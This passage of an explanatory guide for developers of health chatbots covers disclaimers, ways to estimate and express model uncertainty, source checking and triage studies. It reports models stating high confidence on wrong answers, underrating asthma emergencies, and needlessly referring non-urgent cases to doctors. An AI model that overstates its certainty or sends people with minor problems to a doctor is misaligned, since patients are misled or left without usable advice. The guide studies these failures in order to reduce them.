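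The warning would miss the other three errors, and its absence might make those answers look safe. A standing notice can give some protection there, though probably not much. Both sides want the warning to depend on the danger, and they disagree mainly about low-risk questions, such as what "benign" means. A disclaimer on those answers is unlikely to prevent harm and may lead people to skip the next one, so the standing notice is probably enough.

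For riskier questions, a specific notice can replace the usual statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The woman asking about ibuprofen could see this next to the answer:

> This answer may have missed one of your other medicines. Check with a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen.

The notice names an error that could matter to her and is only 18 words long. The app should show it because her question is about combining medicines, whether or not the model rates its answer as doubtful.

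### Rules for developers

The evidence supports some parts of this approach much better than others:

| Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Don't treat a standing notice as enough protection | Fairly good evidence. A basic disclaimer had no effect in a randomised experiment with 512 people, though not on a health decision |
| Choose by rule which questions get a specific notice, and don't leave it to the model | Fairly good evidence that models are inconsistent, from Flathers and colleagues and Knebel and colleagues |
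| Start with medicines, children's doses and urgent symptoms, then adjust after an audit | The severity of possible errors and the developer's own error rates. No trial has compared this with a notice on every answer |
| Include an action, such as asking a pharmacist | General research on warnings, and limited support from Bickmore and colleagues |
| Keep a standing notice visible from the first answer onwards | Judgement, except where the law requires a notice |
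| Put a specific notice next to the advice, in text of the same size | Judgement. Todkar found no significant effect of placement |
| Leave specific notices off low-risk answers | Judgement, based on likely habituation |
| Show patients the same notice when they use medical terms | A precaution, because models gave fewer warnings in answers to clinicians |
| After each update, count notices, disclaimers and referral advice separately in the app | Good evidence that rates vary between models and set-ups |

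## Expressing doubt inside an answer

An uncertainty expression uses words, numbers or highlighting to show how much uncertainty the system assigns to one answer or part of it. A general notice about combining medicines, by contrast, looks the same whether the answer beside it is sound or invented. Uncertainty expressions help patients only if the system assigns more uncertainty to its wrong answers than to its right ones, and if patients respond sensibly to what they see. Current systems distinguish wrong answers from right ones only moderately well. How patients respond depends on the form of the expression, and there is better evidence for a few plain words at the start of an answer than for scores or coloured highlights.

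### Three ways to estimate doubt

The simplest estimate multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the words it chose. If an answer has three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Long answers get small products just because they are long, so researchers often correct for the number of words, T:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

For the three-word answer, this is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

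Word probabilities are fairly good at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones on exam questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, they did this for GPT-4o with an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They are harder to use in conversation, because a model may divide its probability between "5 ml" and "one teaspoon", which are the same dose. They also don't measure how likely a patient is to have a disease, as Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*: "next-word probability is not ...".

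Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers don't reveal word probabilities. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), the stated figure is sometimes better calibrated than the word probabilities, but it changes with the phrasing of the request. The two can also be far apart. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues gave models exam questions that had no correct option. Llama 3 stated an average confidence of 97%, while its word probabilities averaged 28%.

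The third method is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested small models on questions about medical images, found that this method was better calibrated overall than asking the model for a percentage. Changing the prompt did not consistently improve either method.

### Measuring agreement among answers

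Repeated answers rarely match word for word, so the comparison has to be between meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, and then calculated the entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

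H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a parent asks about a child's dose of a liquid medicine, and seven of ten answers say 5 ml, two say 10 ml and one says 2.5 ml. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten matching answers would have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30.

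Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this method had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. For longer passages, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions. A health chatbot could do the same with a reply that covers a dose, a side effect and an interaction.

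Grouping the answers takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made a correct date look uncertain. It might also separate "5 ml" from "5 ml up to four times a day", although both give the same single dose.

Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. A 7–2–1 split scores 0.80 whether the answers are 5, 5.5 and 6 ml or 5, 10 and 50 ml, though the second set could be far more dangerous, so the developer has to assess severity separately. Generating ten answers also costs about ten times as much as generating one. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* used 15 answers for each question about an image.

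### When the model repeats its mistake

Suppose the model answers the woman with the sore knee ten times, and each time tells her that ibuprofen is safe if she leaves four hours between tablets. All the answers fall into one group, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A correct answer repeated ten times gets the same score. The entropy would also be zero if all ten answers left out the risk to her kidneys.

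Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects errors that vary by chance, but doesn't help when a model has learned a mistake from its training text. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the tested versions of o1, Gemini and DeepSeek gave consistent answers far more often than correct ones on a set of clinical problems. Larger models did better than smaller ones but were still overconfident.

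Ten answers can also agree by luck. If a model gives a different answer a quarter of the time, there is about a 6% chance that ten attempts will all match (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Agreement is therefore weak reassurance about a child's dose, and low entropy is a poor reason to remove the notice that the app shows for every question about doses. High entropy is still a good reason to add a warning.

### Calibration error

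A developer who wants to show patients a confidence figure should first check that it matches how often the answers are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

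Here is a small invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The model was right 70 times in all. If it had stated 70% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but patients could not have used that figure to tell which answers to doubt. The AUC reflects this difference, at 0.64 for the model in the table and 0.5 for one that always states 70%. A developer therefore needs both calibration error and AUC.

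Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured calibration on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams:

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 49.8% |

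GPT-5 was well calibrated, and slightly underconfident. The small open models were not, and almost every wrong answer from Mistral came with high confidence.

The researchers also added warnings to the prompt, for example that there might not be enough information for a definite diagnosis. Confidence barely changed, which they call a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the warnings did not alter the clinical details, and accuracy barely changed either, so steady confidence was arguably correct.

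Their other test is more worrying. When they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5, the better-calibrated model, chose the new option only 19% of the time, against 38% for GPT-4o. The wording of the option may explain part of this, because a question can contain enough information even when the right answer is missing from the list. Still, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 81% of cases, and its average confidence fell only to 69%.

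These results don't describe the models people use at the end of 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most recent medical test, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), covers two open models, both of which were strongly overconfident. Adjusting a single setting removed most of the calibration error, but letting a model skip doubtful questions helped substantially only when it was already accurate.

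### What "I'm not sure" does to readers

Even a well-calibrated figure is useful only if it changes what people do. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They gave 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

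One of the AI groups saw answers that expressed no doubt. In the other two, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt instead of "Yes" or "No". The wording was first-person in one group (e.g. "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (e.g. "There is uncertainty, but it seems"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

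| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (out of 5) | Not asked | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Impersonal doubt changed all three in the same direction, but not significantly. People without AI did best, partly because half of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong.

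It is unclear whether "I'm not sure" works better than "There is uncertainty". The groups shown each phrase did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal phrase had the clearer effect, cutting agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The drop for the first-person phrase, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

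Hedges that appeared at random probably helped by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. But the hedges also made this group less willing to use the system in future.

An exploratory analysis by the same researchers allows a rough estimate of when hedging helps. With a first-person hedge, people's accuracy rose by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%) and fell by 3.0 points when it was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%). If these effects held elsewhere, hedging would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers were wrong. If a chatbot with a 3% error rate hedged every answer, its users' accuracy would fall by about 2.7 points. If it hedged only a set of answers that were wrong half the time, accuracy on that set would rise by about 2.7 points.

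The estimates behind this calculation are imprecise, and paid participants answering set questions may behave differently from worried patients. The systems and the public's experience of them have also changed a lot since 2023. But the calculation shows why a hedge that helped in an experiment where half the answers were wrong could do harm in an accurate chatbot.

### Highlighted words and scored steps

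Software can also show doubt in more detail. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 American adults, nearly all of them graduates. As in the earlier experiment, participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. One group saw no doubt, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

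- a bar showing a single percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage for each step
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model's word probability was lower

The word highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% for the group that saw no doubt. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the highlighting didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning diagram didn't change agreement significantly, but people who saw it clicked on the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and did fewer web searches. The single percentage made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked its answers.

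No display improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. (The study's text and table differ slightly on some figures. For example, agreement with wrong answers in the group that saw no doubt is 51.7% in the text and 47.2% in the table. The figures given here come from the text.)

Some participants found the highlighted words useful for deciding what to check, but others called them "visual noise". Marking some words in red may also make the unmarked words around them look verified. A word can have a low probability simply because the model had several good ways to phrase something, so a patient might see "roughly" in red and a wrong dose unmarked.

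### Why both results can hold

The two experiments used similar questions and the same share of wrong answers, but they tested different ways of expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues' hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" that people were looking for. Villavicencio and colleagues added numbers or colours without changing the wording of the answers, so readers still saw a confident sentence. "I'm not sure" is unlikely to reassure anyone, but these displays could, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave high confidence to wrong answers.

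When the AI expressed no doubt, participants also agreed with it less often in the later study (67% of the time) than in the 2023 study (81%). The later participants often said they already knew that AI makes things up, and they had a search tool beside each question, so a warning had less excessive trust to remove. With 48 people in each group, the later study could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

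More detail might help if it came with guidance. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, puts the most important first, explains each one and suggests how to respond. In a test with 18 people, the display made checking more efficient than confidence cues alone did. The texts were not medical, and the study is too small to justify using the design for advice on doses, but it suggests that patients need to know which phrases are doubtful and why.

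### Whether models hedge when they should

Chatbots won't give useful warnings if they sound equally sure of everything. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how decisive an answer sounded with how often 20 further attempts agreed with it. Their score for a single claim is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

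An answer that sounds completely certain scores 0.6 if only 60% of the model's further attempts agree with it. To compare models, the researchers averaged the scores across all levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models they tested scored 0.52 to 0.57 and never hedged unless asked. Telling the models to express doubt raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged high-confidence answers and stated low-confidence ones as certain.

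Training explains part of this reluctance. Kalai and colleagues showed that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Models also learn from text that seldom expresses doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Developers can't solve the problem just by adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data. If the model has learned the answer to one of those questions, the example trains it to express false doubt.

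It is unclear whether newer models express doubt more faithfully. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, most of which write out their reasoning before answering. Training a model to reason did not by itself make its hedging more faithful, and prompts that had helped older models mostly failed. However, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. The conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Gani and colleagues graded the hedging throughout the written reasoning, while patients mostly read the final answer. Different ways of estimating the models' inner confidence also gave different results for the same text.

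None of this work covers health questions or the leading models of late 2026. Researchers are trying to train models directly to express doubt, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

### Doubt about the model and doubt within medicine

"It's not clear" could mean that the chatbot lacks a fact or that medicine has no firm answer, and a patient should respond differently in each case. A pharmacist may know a fact the chatbot lacks. But if medicine has no firm answer, a second opinion may be just as uncertain, and the patient has to decide without certainty. The phrase could also mean that the question left something out.

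| Source of the doubt | Example | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | How a rarely used drug interacts with ibuprofen | Search a reliable source, and otherwise admit the gap |
| The question lacks a detail | Whether she means ibuprofen tablets or gel | Ask her |
| Medicine has no firm answer | Whether one week of ibuprofen would injure her kidneys | Explain what is known and what varies |

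Researchers call the first kind epistemic uncertainty and usually call the other two aleatoric, meaning that more training would not remove them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest declining to answer in aleatoric cases, but that is poor advice for a health chatbot. The chatbot can ask for a missing detail, and patients with an uncertain outlook still need to hear what doctors know.

Repeated sampling doesn't separate the three sources of doubt. The answers may vary because the model lacks the fact, or because some attempts assume tablets and others assume gel. If all ten answers correctly state that doctors can't predict the outcome, the entropy is zero even though the outcome itself is uncertain.

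Wording can help patients tell whether doubt comes from the AI's own limits or from something else. Kim and colleagues asked people why they thought the AI had expressed doubt. Of those who read "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those who read an impersonal phrase. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. A developer could therefore keep "I'm not sure" for gaps in the model, and name the source of any other doubt, as in "Doctors can't predict this" or "It depends on which form you use". A few participants thought the AI was hedging to avoid blame, and patients are more likely to think this if every answer is hedged.

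### When to decline

Declining doubtful questions means withholding some good advice, and the loss can be large. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as current methods do (an AUC of 0.71). Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers, or about 39 for every 100 questions. With an AUC of 0.85, the best they found in realistic tests, the model still lost about 28% of its right answers.

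Some researchers conclude that models should usually answer and express their doubt. They call a wrong answer with a suitable hedge a hypothesis for the user to consider, rather than a hallucination. This makes sense when a patient asks what a line in a blood test might mean, but much less sense when a parent asks about a child's dose at two in the morning, because the parent may have no way to check the answer and may just give the medicine.

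The decision should therefore depend on severity as well as doubt. A developer could start from these rules:

- If the model is doubtful and an error would do little harm, answer and attach the doubt to the part it concerns.
- If a missing detail would change the advice, ask for it before answering.
- If the model is doubtful and an error could do serious harm, decline that part, explain why, and name someone who can answer it.
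- If an error could do serious harm and the model seems confident, answer, but keep the specific notice, because the model may be repeating a mistake.

A chatbot that can't answer one part of a question can still answer the rest. If a parent asks about a child's medicine and the chatbot can't confirm the dose, it can still explain what the medicine is for and tell the parent not to guess. Refusing to answer at all may send people to a worse source.

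### One answer, three ways

The woman with the sore knee asks if she can take ibuprofen for a week with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide. A falsely certain answer might be:

> Yes, you can take ibuprofen for a week. It won't affect your kidneys if you leave four hours between it and your blood pressure tablets.

Nothing in the wording suggests that the four-hour rule is invented. An answer that hedges throughout avoids the false claim but is hardly more useful:

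> I'm not certain, but ibuprofen might affect your blood pressure. It could possibly interact with some medicines, which may or may not include yours. You might want to consider asking someone about it.

Here the well-established risk sounds as doubtful as everything else, and the answer never mentions her kidneys. She could reasonably conclude that nobody knows of a real problem and take the tablets. A better answer is doubtful only where it should be:

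> Don't start ibuprofen tablets until you've spoken to a pharmacist or doctor. Taken with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, they can injure your kidneys, and they can also raise your blood pressure. Doctors can't predict exactly how likely this is in one week. It depends partly on how well your kidneys work now, which you haven't told me. I'm not sure whether ibuprofen gel would be suitable for you, so ask about that too.

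The warning and the action are unhedged because the evidence for them is good. Each later sentence expresses doubt for a different reason: the limits of medicine, a missing detail, and a gap in the model. The doubt about the gel also gives her a question to ask.

Nobody has tested these versions on patients. The third is longer than the others, and its "I'm not sure" comes near the end, while the hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment came first. Putting the doubt near the end suits this question because the safe advice is the part she most needs to read. If the main advice were doubtful, the doubt should come first.

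## Telling users what to check and when to seek care

When OpenAI launched its connected health feature in July 2026, it told people to check important details against the original source. That is more useful than OpenAI's advice to "verify important information", because people know where to look. But the woman with the sore knee might still look up whether ibuprofen helps with knee pain, which was never in doubt, and not ask anyone about taking it with her diuretic.

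Developers can choose which claims to tell users to check. An answer may contain a dozen claims, but usually only one or two could do serious harm if wrong. These tend to be about a dose, an interaction between medicines, or how soon someone needs care. The message to users should identify those claims, name an authoritative source to check them against, and list the symptoms that mean the user should stop chatting and get help.

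| Question | Claim to check | Where to check it | Get urgent help if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? | Whether it is safe with everything on her list | A pharmacist | She has taken it and vomits blood or passes very little urine |
| How much of this medicine can my child have? | The dose for the child's age or weight and this bottle's strength | The label, or a pharmacist | The child has had too much, even if they seem well |
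| Can my wheezing wait until Monday? | How soon he needs care | A nurse advice line, but only if the symptoms are mild | His inhaler isn't helping, or he is too breathless to finish a sentence |

For the parent in the second row, the app could show this beside the answer:

> Check this dose against the bottle's label or with a pharmacist before you give it. If your child has already had too much, call a poison centre now.

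The app should add the right phone number for the user's country itself, because models sometimes give numbers from other countries.

### Checking a source

"Check the sources" is an incomplete instruction because it involves several separate checks. The easiest is whether the page exists, and a quick search will usually expose an invented reference. Links from a live web search mostly lead to real pages, so a working link is weak evidence that the answer is right.

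Next, users can check whether the page supports the claim. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a small workshop experiment, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Six people answered obscure trivia questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some answers linked to a page that supported them, and others to a real but unrelated page. When people opened the source, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting page and 16% of those with an unrelated one. They opened 70% of the sources when the answer included "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't.

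Six people are too few for firm conclusions, and the figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated page but only about 62% of those with a supporting page, although they couldn't tell the two apart without clicking. Health pages are also harder to judge than pages about trivia. A leaflet can confirm the usual dose of ibuprofen without showing that it is safe for someone who takes a diuretic.

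A page cited by a chatbot can exist and support the chatbot's claim but still be a bad source. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada sent 540 queries to six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" According to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), the answers contained 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and only 3.7% led to government and other public institutions.

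| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

These percentages count links, not answers that recommended a treatment. But many of the clinics made unsupported claims about treating these conditions, so a parent could open a link, find the chatbot's claim on the page and feel reassured. About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that nobody had asked about. The researchers think these clinics published pages about stem cells just to appear in searches. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, advises people to "look at the motivation of the people behind the link". This is good advice for the public because it requires no medical knowledge.

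These checks only help if the user opens the page. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. In a pilot, they showed 21 people an answer that contradicted its source, and only one person spotted the error. In the main experiment, people who got an answer straight away opened a source for 46% of the answers. Displays of uncertainty don't reliably help, since one that Villavicencio and colleagues tested made people click on fewer links.

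Developers should therefore do most of the checking themselves. Software can test whether a page loads and look for the sentence that supports the claim, and the app can show that sentence next to the answer. It can also label any page whose owner sells the treatment:

> This page belongs to a clinic that sells stem cell treatment. Ask a doctor who doesn't sell it before you pay for anything.

### What the ChatGPT Health study found

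Claims about how soon someone needs care are the hardest of these to check. In early 2026, many news reports said a study had found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of true emergencies. Medical Economics concluded from the study that the product cannot reliably help people decide whether to go to an emergency room. The figure is accurate but covers only two medical conditions.

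Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a comment such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines.

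Only four of the 60 descriptions were clear emergencies. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of its 64 responses to these four (51.6%), ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency and advised care within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies separately, and it missed none of them.

| Emergency | Information in the message | Responses that rated it too low |
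|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Test results as well | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Test results as well | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The error rate across all six emergencies would be 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The asthma result still matters because people with an obvious emergency may call an ambulance without asking a chatbot, so less obvious emergencies could be more common in chatbot conversations.

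In its explanations of the asthma answers, ChatGPT Health included all the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. It described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then played it down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

### OpenAI's response and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of how it performs in real use. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that requiring ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels may have excluded the more qualified advice an open conversation could produce. But they doubt it would do better with the incomplete information real patients give.

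*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* partly supports OpenAI. The study tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 descriptions. With the original prompt, the models rated the four emergency descriptions too low in 17% of responses. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with one letter.

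Every low rating in the free answers was for advice to get care soon but not immediately. For asthma, the typical advice was to be seen that day at urgent care or an emergency department. Across all 60 descriptions, about 60% of the free answers were conditional, for example "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". A four-level scoring system can't represent such advice well. A physician who checked a small sample of answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

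This test did not include ChatGPT Health, so it can't show that the original result was wrong. It also weakens the case that models perform best when people write in ordinary language. An earlier part of the same research found better accuracy with patient-style messages, but when the researchers kept all the medical facts the same, free-form answers to such messages were slightly less accurate than answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%).

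Longer conversations can cause errors too. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots for services in South Africa, Kenya and India with simulated users who sent several messages. The chatbots recognised emergencies but then withdrew their urgent advice. A single-message test would miss this error, and chatbots that make it could even score higher on user satisfaction. The developers fixed the problems they found before releasing the revised chatbots or expanding their use.

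A smaller test fits the pattern for textbook emergencies. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to an emergency department, while the UK's NHS 111 online symptom checker sent four and told the fifth patient to speak to a nurse.

"ChatGPT misses half of emergencies" is therefore a poor summary for the public. A fairer one would be:

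> In January 2026, ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it often told people with a serious asthma attack to see a doctor in a day or two. OpenAI has changed its models since then.

### Why missed urgency needs a different message

If a chatbot invents a rule about spacing ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, the woman can ask a pharmacist about it before she takes anything. For a man having an asthma attack, the chatbot may have told him nothing false to check, and looking things up could further delay his care. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*, a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A court has yet to decide whether that is true.

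Users can't rely on a chatbot to express uncertainty when its advice is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated the urgency of 23 emergencies too low and stated high confidence every time.

The message for missed urgency should therefore name symptoms that people can notice for themselves, and tell them to act on those symptoms whatever the chatbot advises:

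> Get emergency help if your inhaler isn't working or you're too breathless to finish a sentence, even if this chat or a friend tells you it can wait.

A friend is mentioned because reassurance from other people can affect the chatbot as well as the patient. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, comments from friends or family raised the share of responses with a changed rating from 3.3% to 13.3%. Some changes were towards more urgent care, and most stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

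The developer should also set a fixed rule for when this message appears. ChatGPT Health had a banner offering a suicide crisis line, but it appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. One of these descriptions was of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, even though those results have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

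### When "see a doctor" is no help

If a developer worried about missed emergencies has a chatbot refer nearly everyone to a doctor, as many chatbots already do, users can't tell from the referral which problems are urgent. The referral is also useless to someone who can't get an appointment or pay for one, and it can replace advice that would help at home.

ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than patients needed in 64.8% of its responses to non-urgent cases. It usually suggested a doctor's appointment and never sent these patients to an emergency department. One case was a 24-year-old with a three-day sore throat and a slight temperature who could eat and drink. ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses. It never did so when the message included a negative throat test and a normal blood count, but few people have those results at home. A better answer would explain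 how to ease a sore throat and tell him to get help if he can't swallow fluids or has trouble breathing.

Clinicians differ on how much people should use these tools. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use them because the advice is "substantially better than nothing", though not a replacement for a doctor. Adam Rodman of Harvard advises against using them to judge emergencies but recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" when access to care is limited, and wants safety testing to show where they fail. Another doctor, Thomas Schenk, thinks the models should err on the side of caution because patients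 may not know what to mention.

Rodman's advice is sensible for people who have a doctor, but someone without one can't save their questions for the next appointment. Wachter's comparison is closer to that person's situation, though it doesn't cover the asthma patient, for whom a chatbot that advises waiting could be worse than no chatbot.

In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson offer a way to combine these views through harm reduction, a public health approach in which services such as needle exchanges make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. They argue that patients will use language models whatever anyone advises, so guidance should make that use safer. They also accept small steps, such as checking one piece of information, when the ideal is out of reach.

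In their invented examples, they approve of a patient who asks a chatbot what a term in a blood test means and takes better questions to the appointment. They are more cautious about asking for a medicine's side effects, because a long list without frequencies can frighten someone out of taking it. They advise against asking a general chatbot, instead of a pharmacist or doctor, how a new prescription interacts with other medicines.

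The proposal is an opinion article and includes no test of whether the advice changes what patients do. It also relies heavily on checking with professionals, which some patients can't do. Developers can partly solve this by offering the easiest suitable source first. For a question about a medicine, they could suggest the leaflet, then a pharmacist, then a nurse line, and a doctor's appointment only if those can't settle it. For an emergency, the message should not offer cheaper alternatives. In the United States, hospital emergency departments generally have to examine anyone who arrives, whether or not they can pay, though they may bill the patient later.

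### Asking for missing details

A chatbot can also reduce errors by asking for information the user left out. Many people in the Oxford trial left out information, and Andrew Bean, one of the trial's researchers, told Riddle, "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model." A question such as "Did the headache start suddenly?" might bring out a missing symptom, which a warning that the chatbot may be wrong doesn't do. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public to use these tools, but a question from the chatbot also reaches people who haven't been taught.

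Questions have a drawback, which Zheng and colleagues measured in their main experiment. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements. For half the participants, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
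|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

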